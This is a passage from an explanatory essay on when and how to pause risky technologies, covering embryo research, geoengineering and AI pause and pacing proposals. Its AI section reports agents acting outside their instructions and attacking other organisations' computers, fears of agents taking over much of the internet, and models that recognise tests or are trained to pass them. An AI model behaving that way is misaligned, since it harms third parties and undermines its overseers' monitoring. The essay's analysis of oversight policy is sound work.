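| The loss would be 500 units | 20 units | 20 years |
| The risk falls only to 9% | 1 unit | 1 year |
| The risk falls to 2% | 8 units | 8 years |
| Each year costs 2 units | 4 units | 2 years |
| Nobody learns anything, so the risk stays at 10% | 0 units | Never worthwhile |

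A large danger therefore does not justify a pause unless there is reason to think the danger will be smaller when the pause ends. If the work moves to careless developers and the risk rises to 11 per cent, the pause does harm even without counting the losses from delay.

If each year of research cuts the risk by less than the year before, the best time to end a pause is before the break-even point. Suppose research cuts the risk by 2 percentage points in the first year, 1.2 in the second, 0.5 in the third and 0.3 in the fourth. A four-year pause saves 4 units and costs 4, so it only breaks even, while a two-year pause saves 3.2 and costs 2. With these figures, people should resume after two years, because each further year would cut the risk by less than the 1 percentage point needed to justify the delay.

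There can be a good case for caution even if most warnings are false alarms, provided each pause is effective and loses little. Using the same figures, suppose only one warning in 25 is right, but a one-year pause would completely prevent the harm in that case. Pausing for a year after each of the 25 warnings would lose 25 units and save 100.

### When the loss is permanent

Now suppose that people could withdraw the technology at the first sign of trouble and lose only 20 units. Cutting the risk from 10 to 6 per cent would then reduce the expected loss by just 0.8 units, so even a one-year pause would not be worthwhile. If they could not withdraw it, they would face the full loss of 100 units, and the four-year limit would apply again. Because a faulty phone app is easier to withdraw than a heritable edit, the two deserve different treatment even if they are equally likely to go wrong.

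A permanent loss may also be larger than it first appears, because it includes everything that people would otherwise have done later. Extinction is the extreme case. But treating it as infinitely bad would justify a pause of any length for any reduction in the risk, however tiny. It would also forbid the pause if pausing had even a tiny chance of causing extinction, which is Sunstein's paralysis again. It is better to give extinction a very large but finite weight. The deaths of people who could have been saved during the pause are permanent too, and have to be counted.

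People may reasonably give up more than the average loss to avoid a disaster. Most would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble's average loss is $19.80. A society with this preference could accept losing slightly more than 4 units by pausing. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that this kind of risk-avoidance is a better basis for the precautionary principle than a dislike of unknown probabilities.

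### When nobody knows the probabilities

Someone who doesn't know whether the risk is 5 or 30 per cent can still ask how much a pause would have to reduce it. In the example, a two-year pause has to cut the risk by at least 2 percentage points. She may have a reasonable opinion about whether two years of research could do that.

Gardiner's maximin rule compares options only by their worst outcomes. Going ahead at once could lead to a loss of 100 units, while pausing for two years first could lead to a loss of 102, because the pause leaves some chance of the same loss. The rule therefore favours going ahead at once over the pause, and never using the technology over both, provided that people would give up less than 100 units of benefit by never using it. It can support a ban, or a pause that lasts until the danger has gone, but not a pause that only reduces the danger.

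Other cautious rules can disagree with maximin, so advocates of caution can't just appeal to "the" cautious choice. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a lake that is dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary or might be useless, and would in any case harm animals that drink the water. He counts the death of the lake as a loss of 12 and the harm to the animals as a loss of 5. Maximin favours leaving the lake alone, because the worst possible loss is then 12, compared with 17 if the lake is treated. The minimax regret rule, which compares each choice with what would have been best in hindsight, favours treatment, because leaving the lake alone could turn out 7 units worse than treating it, while treating it could turn out only 5 units worse than leaving it alone.

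### Applying the calculation to AI

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) attempts a similar calculation for AI. He imagines a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay no AI milestone by more than a year. Whether she can keep both promises depends on how far safety research lowers that risk, which nobody has measured.

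Without any safety research, the final model in Gan's scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Researchers would have to halve that danger nearly six times. Even if the developer devoted all its computing to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the work would take at least 17 of the 30 months allowed for development. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could satisfy both promises.

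He suggests that the developer do safety research first and build the more powerful models afterwards. If safety research is just productive enough for one version of this plan to keep both promises, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed if research is as productive as he assumes. Customers would lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years, but all of it over the first two. These figures are based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not on measurements, so they illustrate the trade-off but don't establish how long a regulator should wait.

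Gan also explains why it matters what developers do during a pause. A pause stops the danger that comes from making models more capable, but not the danger that comes from running existing models. One proposal would have developers stop all research and use their computing to serve customers. They would then learn nothing about safety during the pause, which is the case in the last row of the table above. A version that moves the computing from capability research to safety research has a much better chance of being worth the delay.

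### What a justified pause must specify

The scope of a pause should follow from the danger. If the fear is that genetic modification will injure a child, the pause should cover pregnancies but not laboratory studies. If the fear is that a more capable AI model will escape control, the pause should cover training that model but not using safer ones. Someone must also be able to check who is complying. Gan finds that different rules require inspectors to observe different things. To enforce a pause on capability research, for example, inspectors would need to know that developers had stopped it and that computing labelled "safety" was really being used for safety.

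The **purpose** of a pause has to be something people can do during it, such as testing a containment method or setting up a regulator. The purpose also determines who should do the work and who should pay them. Time to "reflect" is too vague a purpose unless somebody is responsible for organising the reflection and has to produce something by the end.

A pause also needs a **condition for ending**. A fixed date is easy to understand, but the work may finish early or fail. Bostrom prefers a policy that responds to evidence, with an earlier launch if a system passes safety tests and a later one if it keeps failing. This makes sense if the tests are informative, but a developer might train a model to pass them. A pause could combine a condition with a date for review. If researchers have learned little by then, the pause's supporters should have to give a new reason to continue it or argue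 openly for a ban.

Finally, the **decision-maker** must have the authority to continue the pause or end it. Developers know the technology best, but they stand to profit from resuming. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* adds that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger gambles than would be right for humanity. A committee that loses nothing by waiting is biased towards extending the pause. The decision should therefore rest with a body that answers to the people bearing the risk, and patients, the public and independent experts should all be able to question the evidence before it decides.

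## How can ethical deliberation act before a technology is in use?

People can discuss the ethics of a technology when a legislature is deciding what research to fund, while scientists are designing their experiments, or just before a particular test. The organisers of the Asilomar conference limited it to laboratory safety and left the wider questions for later. Since then, governments, research funders and academics have tried several ways of raising such questions early. Most of these methods produce only advice, but a few let someone withhold funding or permission.

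### Advising legislators

Technology assessment means studying a new technology's likely effects to inform the people who must decide about it. The US Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972. Congressional committees asked it for studies, its staff consulted outside experts, and a board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans supervised the work. A typical report set out several policies and the likely results of each, without recommending one. The office could not delay a technology, and Congress was free to ignore its reports. In 1995 a new Republican majority stopped funding it.

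The Danish Board of Technology involved ordinary citizens through consensus conferences. About 15 people with no special knowledge spent two weekends learning about a technology and choosing their questions. They then questioned experts in public, wrote a report and presented it to politicians and journalists. The first conference, in 1987, dealt with genetic engineering in industry and farming. According to Richard Sclove, an American advocate of the method, Denmark's parliament afterwards excluded genetically modified animals from its first biotechnology research programme. Some legislators may have wanted this exclusion anyway, but the panel reported at a useful time, since it is easier not to fund research than to shut it down later.

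Assessors also face Collingridge's dilemma, because there is little to study while a technology is still easy to change. Researchers in the Netherlands responded with constructive technology assessment, which brings designers together with users and critics while a product is still being developed, but leaves the designers to decide whether to act on what they hear.

### Ethics money in the genome budget

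In 1988 James Watson, the head of the NIH's genome research, announced that part of the money for the Human Genome Project, which aimed to read the whole sequence of human DNA, would go to ethics. From 1990 the NIH spent 3 per cent, and later 5 per cent, of its genome budget on studying the project's ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI).

The ELSI programme works mainly by giving grants to scholars, who publish their results. Early grants paid for research on how clinics should offer tests for the cystic fibrosis gene and how insurers might misuse genetic information. This work began more than a decade before the Human Genome Project finished in 2003. But the grant-holders could not slow the sequencing, and no official had to respond to their findings. In 1992 a congressional committee complained that the programme had no proper way of turning its research into policy.

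In 2008 Congress barred health insurers and employers from discriminating against people because of their genes. ELSI researchers had studied this problem for years, but patients' groups and scientists had also campaigned for the law, so the programme's influence is hard to judge. The programme concentrated on how society should cope with genetic knowledge, not on whether to seek it. That was a reasonable limit for sequencing, which few people thought wrong in itself. A programme on heritable editing with the same limit would leave out the main question, which is whether to do it at all.

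### Anticipatory governance and responsible innovation

The political scientist David Guston uses the term anticipatory governance for a society's ability to manage new technologies while it still can. He divides it into foresight, engagement and integration. Foresight means working out several plausible futures rather than predicting one, and engagement means discussing them with the public. Integration means having social scientists and ethicists work alongside the scientists developing the technology. From 2005 Guston directed a centre at Arizona State University that tried all three on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules.

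Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013), in *Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation*, ask researchers and their funders for four things:

1. **Anticipation:** asking what might happen, including results that nobody intends.
2. **Reflexivity:** examining their own assumptions and motives.
3. **Inclusion:** hearing from the public and other outsiders early on.
4. **Responsiveness:** changing the direction or pace of the work in light of the answers.

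Responsiveness is the hardest part of the framework, because a scientist who has already won a grant and hired staff loses something by changing course. Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council adopted a version of the framework in 2013 but left researchers to decide how to apply it.

### The balloon that never flew

The framework drew on a dispute over a British project called SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering). Its scientists were investigating whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. Most of them worked in laboratories or with computer models, but the engineers also planned to fly a balloon above a disused airfield in Norfolk and pump water up to it through a one-kilometre hose. A working system would need a hose about 20 times as long.

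The test would have released roughly a bathtub of water, which could not have affected the climate. A review of its physical safety alone would have had little to discuss. However, the research councils that funded SPICE also required the test to pass a "stage gate", a procedure from product development in which a project must meet set criteria before it gets money for its next stage. An independent panel, which Macnaghten chaired, met in June 2011. It asked whether the team had:

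1. identified the risks of the test and reduced them to an acceptable level;
2. complied with the relevant regulations;
3. planned how to explain the nature and purpose of the project clearly;
4. described how people might eventually use the technology, with what effects, and arranged to keep reviewing this;
5. arranged to find out what the public and interested groups thought.

The panel was satisfied on safety and regulation but wanted more work on the other three points. That September the research councils postponed the test for six months. Meanwhile the ETC Group, which campaigns on new technologies, and dozens of other organisations asked the government to cancel it because they saw the hose as a first step towards using the technology. Nick Pidgeon and colleagues ran workshops where members of the public discussed SPICE. Most participants were willing to let the test happen, though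 few were comfortable with actually putting particles into the stratosphere.

In May 2012 the project's leader, the Bristol scientist Matthew Watson, announced that the team had cancelled the test. He said the main reasons were that no agreed rules existed for outdoor geoengineering experiments and that people involved in the project had applied for a patent on similar technology without some of their colleagues knowing. The laboratory work and modelling continued.

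The panel did not forbid the test, and without the patent dispute the balloon might have flown later. But the funders' decision to wait gave the team time to discover that it had a conflict of interest and no rules to work under. Without the stage gate, the test would probably have gone ahead in autumn 2011.

Critics can fairly object that the review obstructed a harmless experiment because of a technology nobody had decided to use. But the engineers wanted to fly the balloon to learn whether such a system could work, so it was reasonable to ask what they wanted the system for. It would have been better to ask before the councils awarded the grant, because by 2011 the team had already designed the test and chosen a site.

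### Ethicists in laboratories

The integration that Guston recommends can be as simple as asking scientists questions while they work. Erik Fisher, then a researcher at the University of Colorado, joined a nanotechnology engineering laboratory and regularly asked its members what decision they were facing, what considerations mattered, what else they could do and what might follow. He had no power to stop their work, but he reported that some of the engineers changed their experiments and safety practices because of his questions. He later organised similar placements, typically of 12 weeks, in laboratories in several countries.

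This suggests that questions can influence research even when the person asking them has no authority. But much of the evidence comes from the embedded researchers themselves, who hoped the method would work. The changes they report mostly concern how scientists did the research, not whether to do it.

### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its "broader impact". Researchers had to discuss the ethics of their work and its possible effects on society, good and bad, or say that this did not apply. Reviewers could refer a troubling paper to ethics specialists, but the conference told researchers that a poor statement would not by itself lead to rejection.

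*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analysed a sample of the statements. Researchers wrote about bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, but varied in how specific they were and whether they suggested remedies. The conference replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist in 2021.

The required statement came too late to change much. Researchers wrote it when they had finished their experiments and wanted to publish, so it could affect only their next project. Stanford University tried intervening earlier, in a large AI grant programme. Before receiving any money, applicants had to describe the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them, and then discuss this with a panel from several disciplines.

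Bernstein and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review*, report that 58 per cent of the researchers who answered a survey thought the review process had influenced the design of their project. The survey was small, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 77 per cent, and the researchers may have wanted to please a panel that had just approved their funding. Even so, the result is encouraging, because the applicants could still change their plans.

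### Is early ethics just speculation?

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann argues in *If and Then* (2007) that writers on ethics often suppose a technology might become possible and soon treat it as an urgent problem. Because ethical attention is scarce, he says, ethicists who focus on remote kinds of human enhancement neglect technologies that people are already building. Rebecca Roache replied in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008) that avoiding speculation would leave new science without ethical guidance. She thinks ethicists should concentrate on what is most valuable, even if it isn't the most likely to happen.

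Some distant possibilities deserve early work because laws take years to prepare, although Nordmann is right that an "if" can turn into a "when" without new evidence. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British advisory body, wants the government to start considering eggs and sperm made from stem cells. Some scientists have predicted that viable human ones could be about seven years away. They could help infertile people and same-sex couples have genetically related children, and might let scientists avoid mosaicism in edited embryos. Parliament can ask who would regulate such cells without accepting the forecast. Writing detailed rules now for genetic edits that raise intelligence would be much harder to justify, since nobody knows how to make them.

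Other early questions are hardly speculative, because scientists already grow neural organoids, small models of parts of the brain, from stem cells. In May 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) called for guidance on good practice in this research, and by the end of October it had formed an alliance to write that guidance.

### Changing the order in which people build things

Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development in 2002, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. The aim is to change which technologies arrive first, without necessarily stopping any of them.

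Scientists did something similar with recombinant DNA when they developed weakened bacteria before running the riskier experiments. Gan's plan to put AI safety research first follows the same principle. Anyone who controls funding or permission can apply this principle. A government could fund vaccines before funding research that makes viruses more dangerous, or a regulator could refuse a licence until a safeguard is ready.

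One advantage of protective technology is that it can help even if other people ignore the policy. A country can stockpile vaccines, for example, without persuading its rivals to stop anything. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that even if it is too difficult to prevent a risky technology, we may still reduce the danger by speeding up protection against it.

The main difficulty is deciding which technologies are protective. A method for predicting how a virus will evolve could help someone design a vaccine or a more dangerous virus. Making a dangerous system safer can also make it easier to sell, which brings in money for the next one. However, funders only need to judge which of two projects should come first, and that is easier than forecasting everything either will do. The approach does not address the objection that a technology is wrong in itself.

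### Citizens' juries on genome editing

A citizens' jury usually has between 12 and 25 members, and a citizens' assembly about 100 or more. Organisers typically pick people partly by lottery, so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education. The members hear from experts and campaigners, question them, discuss the issue in small groups with a trained facilitator, and then vote or write recommendations. Because they spend days on the issue, their opinions are better informed than those people give in polls. Their conclusions are almost always advisory.

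In September 2022 a British jury spent four days discussing the editing of human embryos. All 21 members had experience of genetic conditions, as patients or in their families. The organisers asked whether there were any circumstances in which the government should consider changing the law to allow editing for serious genetic conditions. Seventeen voted yes and four voted no.

This shows that people with a personal stake can disagree, which is useful to know when campaigners on both sides claim to speak for patients. It is weak evidence of what the whole country would decide, because the jury left out everyone without such experience, and a juror could vote to "consider" a change in some circumstances while opposing every actual proposal.

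*Global Citizen Deliberation on Genome Editing* (Dryzek et al., 2020) proposed an assembly of at least 100 people from around the world, none of whom had worked or campaigned on the subject. Such an assembly would include only a tiny sample of humanity, and no world government exists to receive its advice. But it would be a better answer to the 2015 summit's demand for "broad societal consensus" than leaving each expert committee to guess what the public wants.

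### The 14-day limit on embryo research

In 1984, Warnock's committee recommended that Britain allow research on human embryos but require every experiment to end within 14 days of fertilisation. An American advisory board had suggested the same limit in 1979. At the time, nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for that long, and the idea of going further was "purely imaginary", according to *Human embryo research*, an article by the British law firm Bristows.

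The primitive streak, a line of cells along which the body's main axis will form, appears at about 14 days. Before then an embryo can split into identical twins, so some philosophers deny that it is an individual. Warnock admitted that the exact number was arbitrary but denied that the committee had drawn it "out of a hat", according to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026). She wanted a limit that researchers could not misread, and she said that "everyone can count up to 14".

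Parliament put the limit into the 1990 Act. Researchers must stop at 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first. They also need a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the regulator the Act created. Most other countries that permit embryo research adopted similar limits.

For a quarter of a century the 14-day limit had little practical effect, because embryos in the laboratory rarely survived much longer than a week. Then in 2016 teams at Cambridge and at Rockefeller University in New York kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days, and ended the experiments to stay within the limit. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics reports that researchers now destroy embryos at 14 days because of the law rather than a lack of technology.

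Pressure to relax the 14-day limit on embryo research grew once it affected real experiments. In May 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its advice that scientists stop at two weeks (Genetic Literacy Project, *International guidance limiting human embryo research to 14 days has been relaxed*, 2021). It set no new limit and recommended public engagement before countries changed their rules. The Health Council of the Netherlands, which advises the Dutch government, recommended a 28-day limit in *The 14-day rule in the Dutch Embryo Act* (2023). In 2024, the HFEA recommended that Parliament extend the British limit to 28 days as well (Progress Educational Trust, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*).

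### Should it move to 28 days?

In the third and fourth weeks, an embryo forms its basic body plan and the beginnings of its organs. Scientists know little about this stage, and supporters of extending the limit on embryo research hope that studying it would help explain miscarriages and congenital disorders. After about 28 days, researchers can sometimes study tissue from terminated pregnancies instead. The Progress Educational Trust, a charity that campaigns for the extension, says the present limit discourages even shorter projects, because few researchers want to plan experiments that come close to breaking the law.

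Opponents can reply that a limit is of little use if people move it as soon as it stops them doing something. Whether this is convincing depends on why a person accepted the 14-day limit. If she thinks an individual with moral claims exists once the primitive streak appears, better laboratory methods give her no reason to change her mind. If she saw the limit as a compromise between people who disagree about embryos, she can accept a new one, as long as the people who dislike it also have a say.

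The Dutch advisers reasoned more like the second person. They found no clear moral threshold before a late stage of embryonic development and offered 28 days as a pragmatic limit, according to Progress Educational Trust's *The Dutch Embryo Act at a crossroads*. The position is coherent, but opponents have good reason to ask why the limit would last once scientists could reach day 29.

British campaigners cite two polls and a 2023 public dialogue as signs that the public is open to extending the 14-day rule on embryo research. Following the 2023 dialogue's recommendation to involve more people from different communities, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics organised a larger one. According to its *Citizens’ Summit to explore public views on future of the ‘14-day rule’* (2026), more than 100 people who reflected the UK population would meet for 25 hours over six sessions. They would learn about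 embryo research, hear from people with different views and listen to fictional scenes about possible futures. In one, a father and daughter disagree about embryo research and their Christian faith. Another 135 people, including some from groups that medical research often overlooks, had already taken part in separate conversations.

An outside group of academics, doctors and others oversaw the public dialogue on the 14-day rule for human embryo research. Its members wanted to know whether participants had changed their minds during the process, and why. They also advised Ipsos, the polling company writing the report, to include people who wanted a lower limit or no limit, according to Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *14-day rule for Human Embryo Research Public Dialogue Oversight Group Meeting 5* (2026). This was good advice, because a report with chapters only on keeping or extending the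 limit would make keeping it, a middle position, look like the most restrictive one.

The council planned to publish the results in autumn 2026. The results can inform ministers and Parliament, but only Parliament can change the British limit, which was still 14 days in late 2026. In House of Lords proceedings on 1 July, recorded in Westminster Brief's *IVF Treatment* (2026), the government said it was considering a range of reforms to fertility regulation.

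The Dutch government is also waiting for a public dialogue, which it expects to hold in 2027. Meanwhile, on 10 November 2026, the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 to lift a different restriction, a nominally temporary ban on creating embryos for research, according to Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026). Since 2002 the ban had limited researchers to embryos left over from IVF. The new law keeps the 14-day limit and forbids implanting the embryos. It takes effect once a royal decree sets the date, according to f-news' *Niederlande*.

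### What an early limit can do

The 14-day limit was easy to agree on partly because it didn't stop scientists from doing anything they could do in 1990. In return, researchers got legal permission for work that Parliament had nearly banned. The years since 2016 are a better test, and the British limit has remained in place for those ten years while scientists, the regulator and some ethicists argued against it. It has lasted because only Parliament can amend the Act that contains it, and because researchers need licences. The stem cell society, by contrast, could relax its own guideline without asking any legislature.

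The limit also doesn't cover embryo models, which nobody foresaw in 1984. Scientists make these by growing stem cells into structures that resemble early embryos, without fertilising an egg. British law doesn't regulate research on the models, so scientists have had a voluntary code since 2024. In Australia, a legal interpretation that treats the models like embryos has effectively halted the research. The Nuffield Council wants Parliament to say that the models are not embryos, but also to ban implanting them. An early rule can therefore work well for an experiment that people can already describe, but someone has to keep checking whether scientists have found another way to do much the same thing.

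### The global observatory

Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha, who criticised Asilomar's narrow agenda, wanted a permanent forum for the questions that scientific committees leave out. Jasanoff and Hurlbut set out the plan in *A Global Observatory for Gene Editing*, published in *Nature* in March 2018. An international network of scholars and organisations would collect ethical and political responses to gene editing from many cultures, study where people disagreed, and hold regular meetings. It would not license experiments or seek a quick consensus. Its founders wanted to widen the debate before a small group of experts had decided which questions it would cover.

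He Jiankui announced his experiment eight months later. The three scholars went on to create the Global Observatory for Genome Editing, which held an international summit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in May 2025. The plan partly succeeded, since the network does bring people together. But it is an academic project without official standing, so governments and scientific academies can ignore its conclusions. Jasanoff and her colleagues might answer that an official body would soon have adopted the same narrow agenda as the summits.

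### Ethics as cover

Critics use the term "ethics washing" for ethical discussion that makes an organisation look responsible without changing what it does. In 2019 the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger accused a group advising the European Commission on AI of this, although he was a member himself. He had helped to draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons. After other members objected, the group called them "critical concerns" in its published guidelines. Metzinger also complained that only four of the group's 52 members were ethicists and that industry dominated it.

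The Nuffield Council has faced the same accusation, though not over embryo research. In *The tragic death of a young woman and an exercise in ethics-washing*, the Anscombe Bioethics Centre, a Catholic institute, objects to the council's review of disputes between parents and doctors over children's care. It complains that the government blocked an amendment to give parents more say, then commissioned a review that counted the lack of legal change against the proposal. This is only one side's account, but a government can use a review to delay a decision or to make one it has already taken look impartial.

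It is hard to prove that an organisation held a discussion in bad faith, but easier to check who chose the question, whether "no" was a possible answer, and what happened to advice the organisation disliked. The SPICE review does well on these tests because the funders postponed the experiment when the panel was not satisfied. The ELSI programme does worse because its researchers could publish criticism but could not make anyone respond. The same tests apply to outside evaluators in AI companies.

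Deliberation can be worthwhile without a veto. A government that convenes a jury can promise beforehand to publish the jury's conclusions, respond to them by a set date, and leave the law or the funding unchanged until it has done both. The twenty-one jurors should not be able to forbid a medical treatment themselves, because they are unelected and voters could not remove them if they chose badly.

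## What has been done to pause or slow AI?

Nobody has stopped AI development as a whole, but in 2026 two leading companies said they had paused or delayed parts of their own work. By then almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI systems, and 44 per cent of American adults had tried ChatGPT. In November Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $81 billion from investors in the largest share listing on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. MSCI added the shares to its indexes on 30 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. The many funds that copy those indexes then had to buy the shares, so people with ordinary savings may now own a little of a frontier AI company without having chosen to.

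Most proposals for a pause would leave existing products on sale and stop or delay the training of more capable models. Shareholders, however, expect that training to continue.

### The six-month pause proposed in 2023

In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter. It called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, and Elon Musk both signed it. The signatories feared that laboratories were racing to build systems nobody could reliably control. They wanted the laboratories and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly.

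No leading laboratory announced a pause. That April, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company was not yet training GPT-5, but he thought the letter lacked technical detail about what to pause. Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, the same year. Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety that November, though the letter's influence on it is unclear.

Altman had a point about the detail, because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or how much computing its training took, so another company could not have known whether its next model would break the pause. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA work in 1974 named two types of experiment, and some of the people best able to do them signed the letter. Few of the 2023 signatories ran a laboratory training frontier models.

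Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because developers could not have used the time well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that the models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He says that studying them to learn how to control dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

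This is a reasonable objection to pausing for the sake of laboratory research, but governments could also have used the six months to start writing laws, which did not require a more dangerous model. Waiting also made it harder to slow down, as in the Collingridge dilemma. Amodei now has the evidence he thinks was missing in 2023, but his company has shareholders and far more to lose by slowing down.

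### Proposals to forbid superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would not apply to other AI, and it would last until there was broad scientific agreement that people could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so.

These conditions resemble those the 2015 summit set for heritable editing, which were safety and "broad societal consensus". They share the weakness that nobody is responsible for deciding when the public has agreed. AI poses a further difficulty, because a developer can't be sure before training a model how capable it will be, whereas a clinic knows when it is about to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A ban on superintelligence therefore needs some limit that inspectors can measure before a model reaches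 that level.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett works, proposed such a limit the following month in a draft international agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition that forbade any training run using more than 10²⁴ calculations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 20 times as many, so the agreement would rule out training another model on that scale. Owners of more than about 16 top-end AI chips would have to keep them where inspectors could monitor them. The agreement would also stop research that could help developers get round the limit, and it would last until AI could be developed without the danger of catastrophe. The draft's supporters admitted that the political will for it did not yet exist.

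An October 2026 proposal relies instead on chips that can run a finished model but cannot train a new one. The thousands of chips in a frontier training run have to exchange results constantly, so a manufacturer could in principle prevent training by restricting the connections that only training needs. The few factories that make advanced chips would in effect enforce the limit, and it would last as long as the chips did. But it would not affect the chips already in data centres. Running and training are also hard to separate, since developers do much of their post-training by running a model many times and rewarding its better answers.

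### From pausing to pacing

In June 2026 Anthropic said the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* explains that the company wanted developers to build the means for a pause before they needed it. Developers would pause if recursive self-improvement went faster than society could manage.

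Pacing, a more modest idea, means slowing AI development rather than stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that he had become convinced pacing was necessary because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because during 2026 AI agents at OpenAI and other companies had acted outside their instructions, in some cases attacking other organisations' computers. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

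Amodei proposed that each frontier company give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wanted companies to start setting standards voluntarily, because laws take time.

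*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) set out what a law should contain. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The government could block the training or use of a model that reached a set level of capability without matching improvements in safety.

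The most original part of Amodei's proposal is a limit on the speed of AI self-improvement. As soon as a new model is ready, a company can now use it to write code and plan experiments for the next one. The proposal would require the company to wait 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Researchers could still use older models in the meantime.

The wait would matter more as AI took over more of the work of building new models. If each model had to help build the next, and did so almost instantly, a 60-day wait would allow at most six generations a year and a 14-day wait at most 26. Either wait would slow a company much less if its models took many months to build.

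Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it lost that belief.

### A limit on how well models predict text

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different kind of limit in November 2026. During pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it has not seen. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the token that came next. Lower is better. If a model always gave the right token a probability of 50 per cent, its log-perplexity would be 0.69.

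The first two columns below come from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The third converts each figure into a typical probability, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is standard.

| Stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4, which could reason usefully in steps | 0.91 | 40% |
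| A model that began solving open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

The probabilities change surprisingly little for such different models. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which number, and he doesn't know what will appear next. He also expects better models to be harder to monitor, partly because they will more often recognise that they are being tested. He therefore wants companies to agree on a limit based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross it until their ability to monitor AI behaviour reached a specific milestone, and then they would set the next limit.

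This would give a pause a measurable starting point, which the 2023 letter lacked. But OpenAI measured perplexity on its own internal code, which other companies can't use as a common test. Companies would have to agree on a test text and keep it out of their training data. Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model gains from post-training, as Pachocki admits, so a company that reached the limit could stop pre-training and make its model more capable in other ways.

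Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his own company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls the measure an excellent research tool but thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Developers could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, which could stay within the limit because it would predict ordinary text badly. They think a perplexity limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of pacing.

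On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned the idea into a general policy. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. It also says developers should have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future. Tech Trenches notes that the policy has no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body.

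The table compares the main proposals.

| Proposal | Trigger | What it would stop or slow | Duration | Enforcement | Condition for ending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open letter, March 2023 | A race to build systems nobody can control | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Companies, or governments if companies did not act | Six months passed and shared safety rules written |
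| Statement, October 2025 | Plans to build superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | No fixed date | Not specified | Scientific agreement on safety, and public support |
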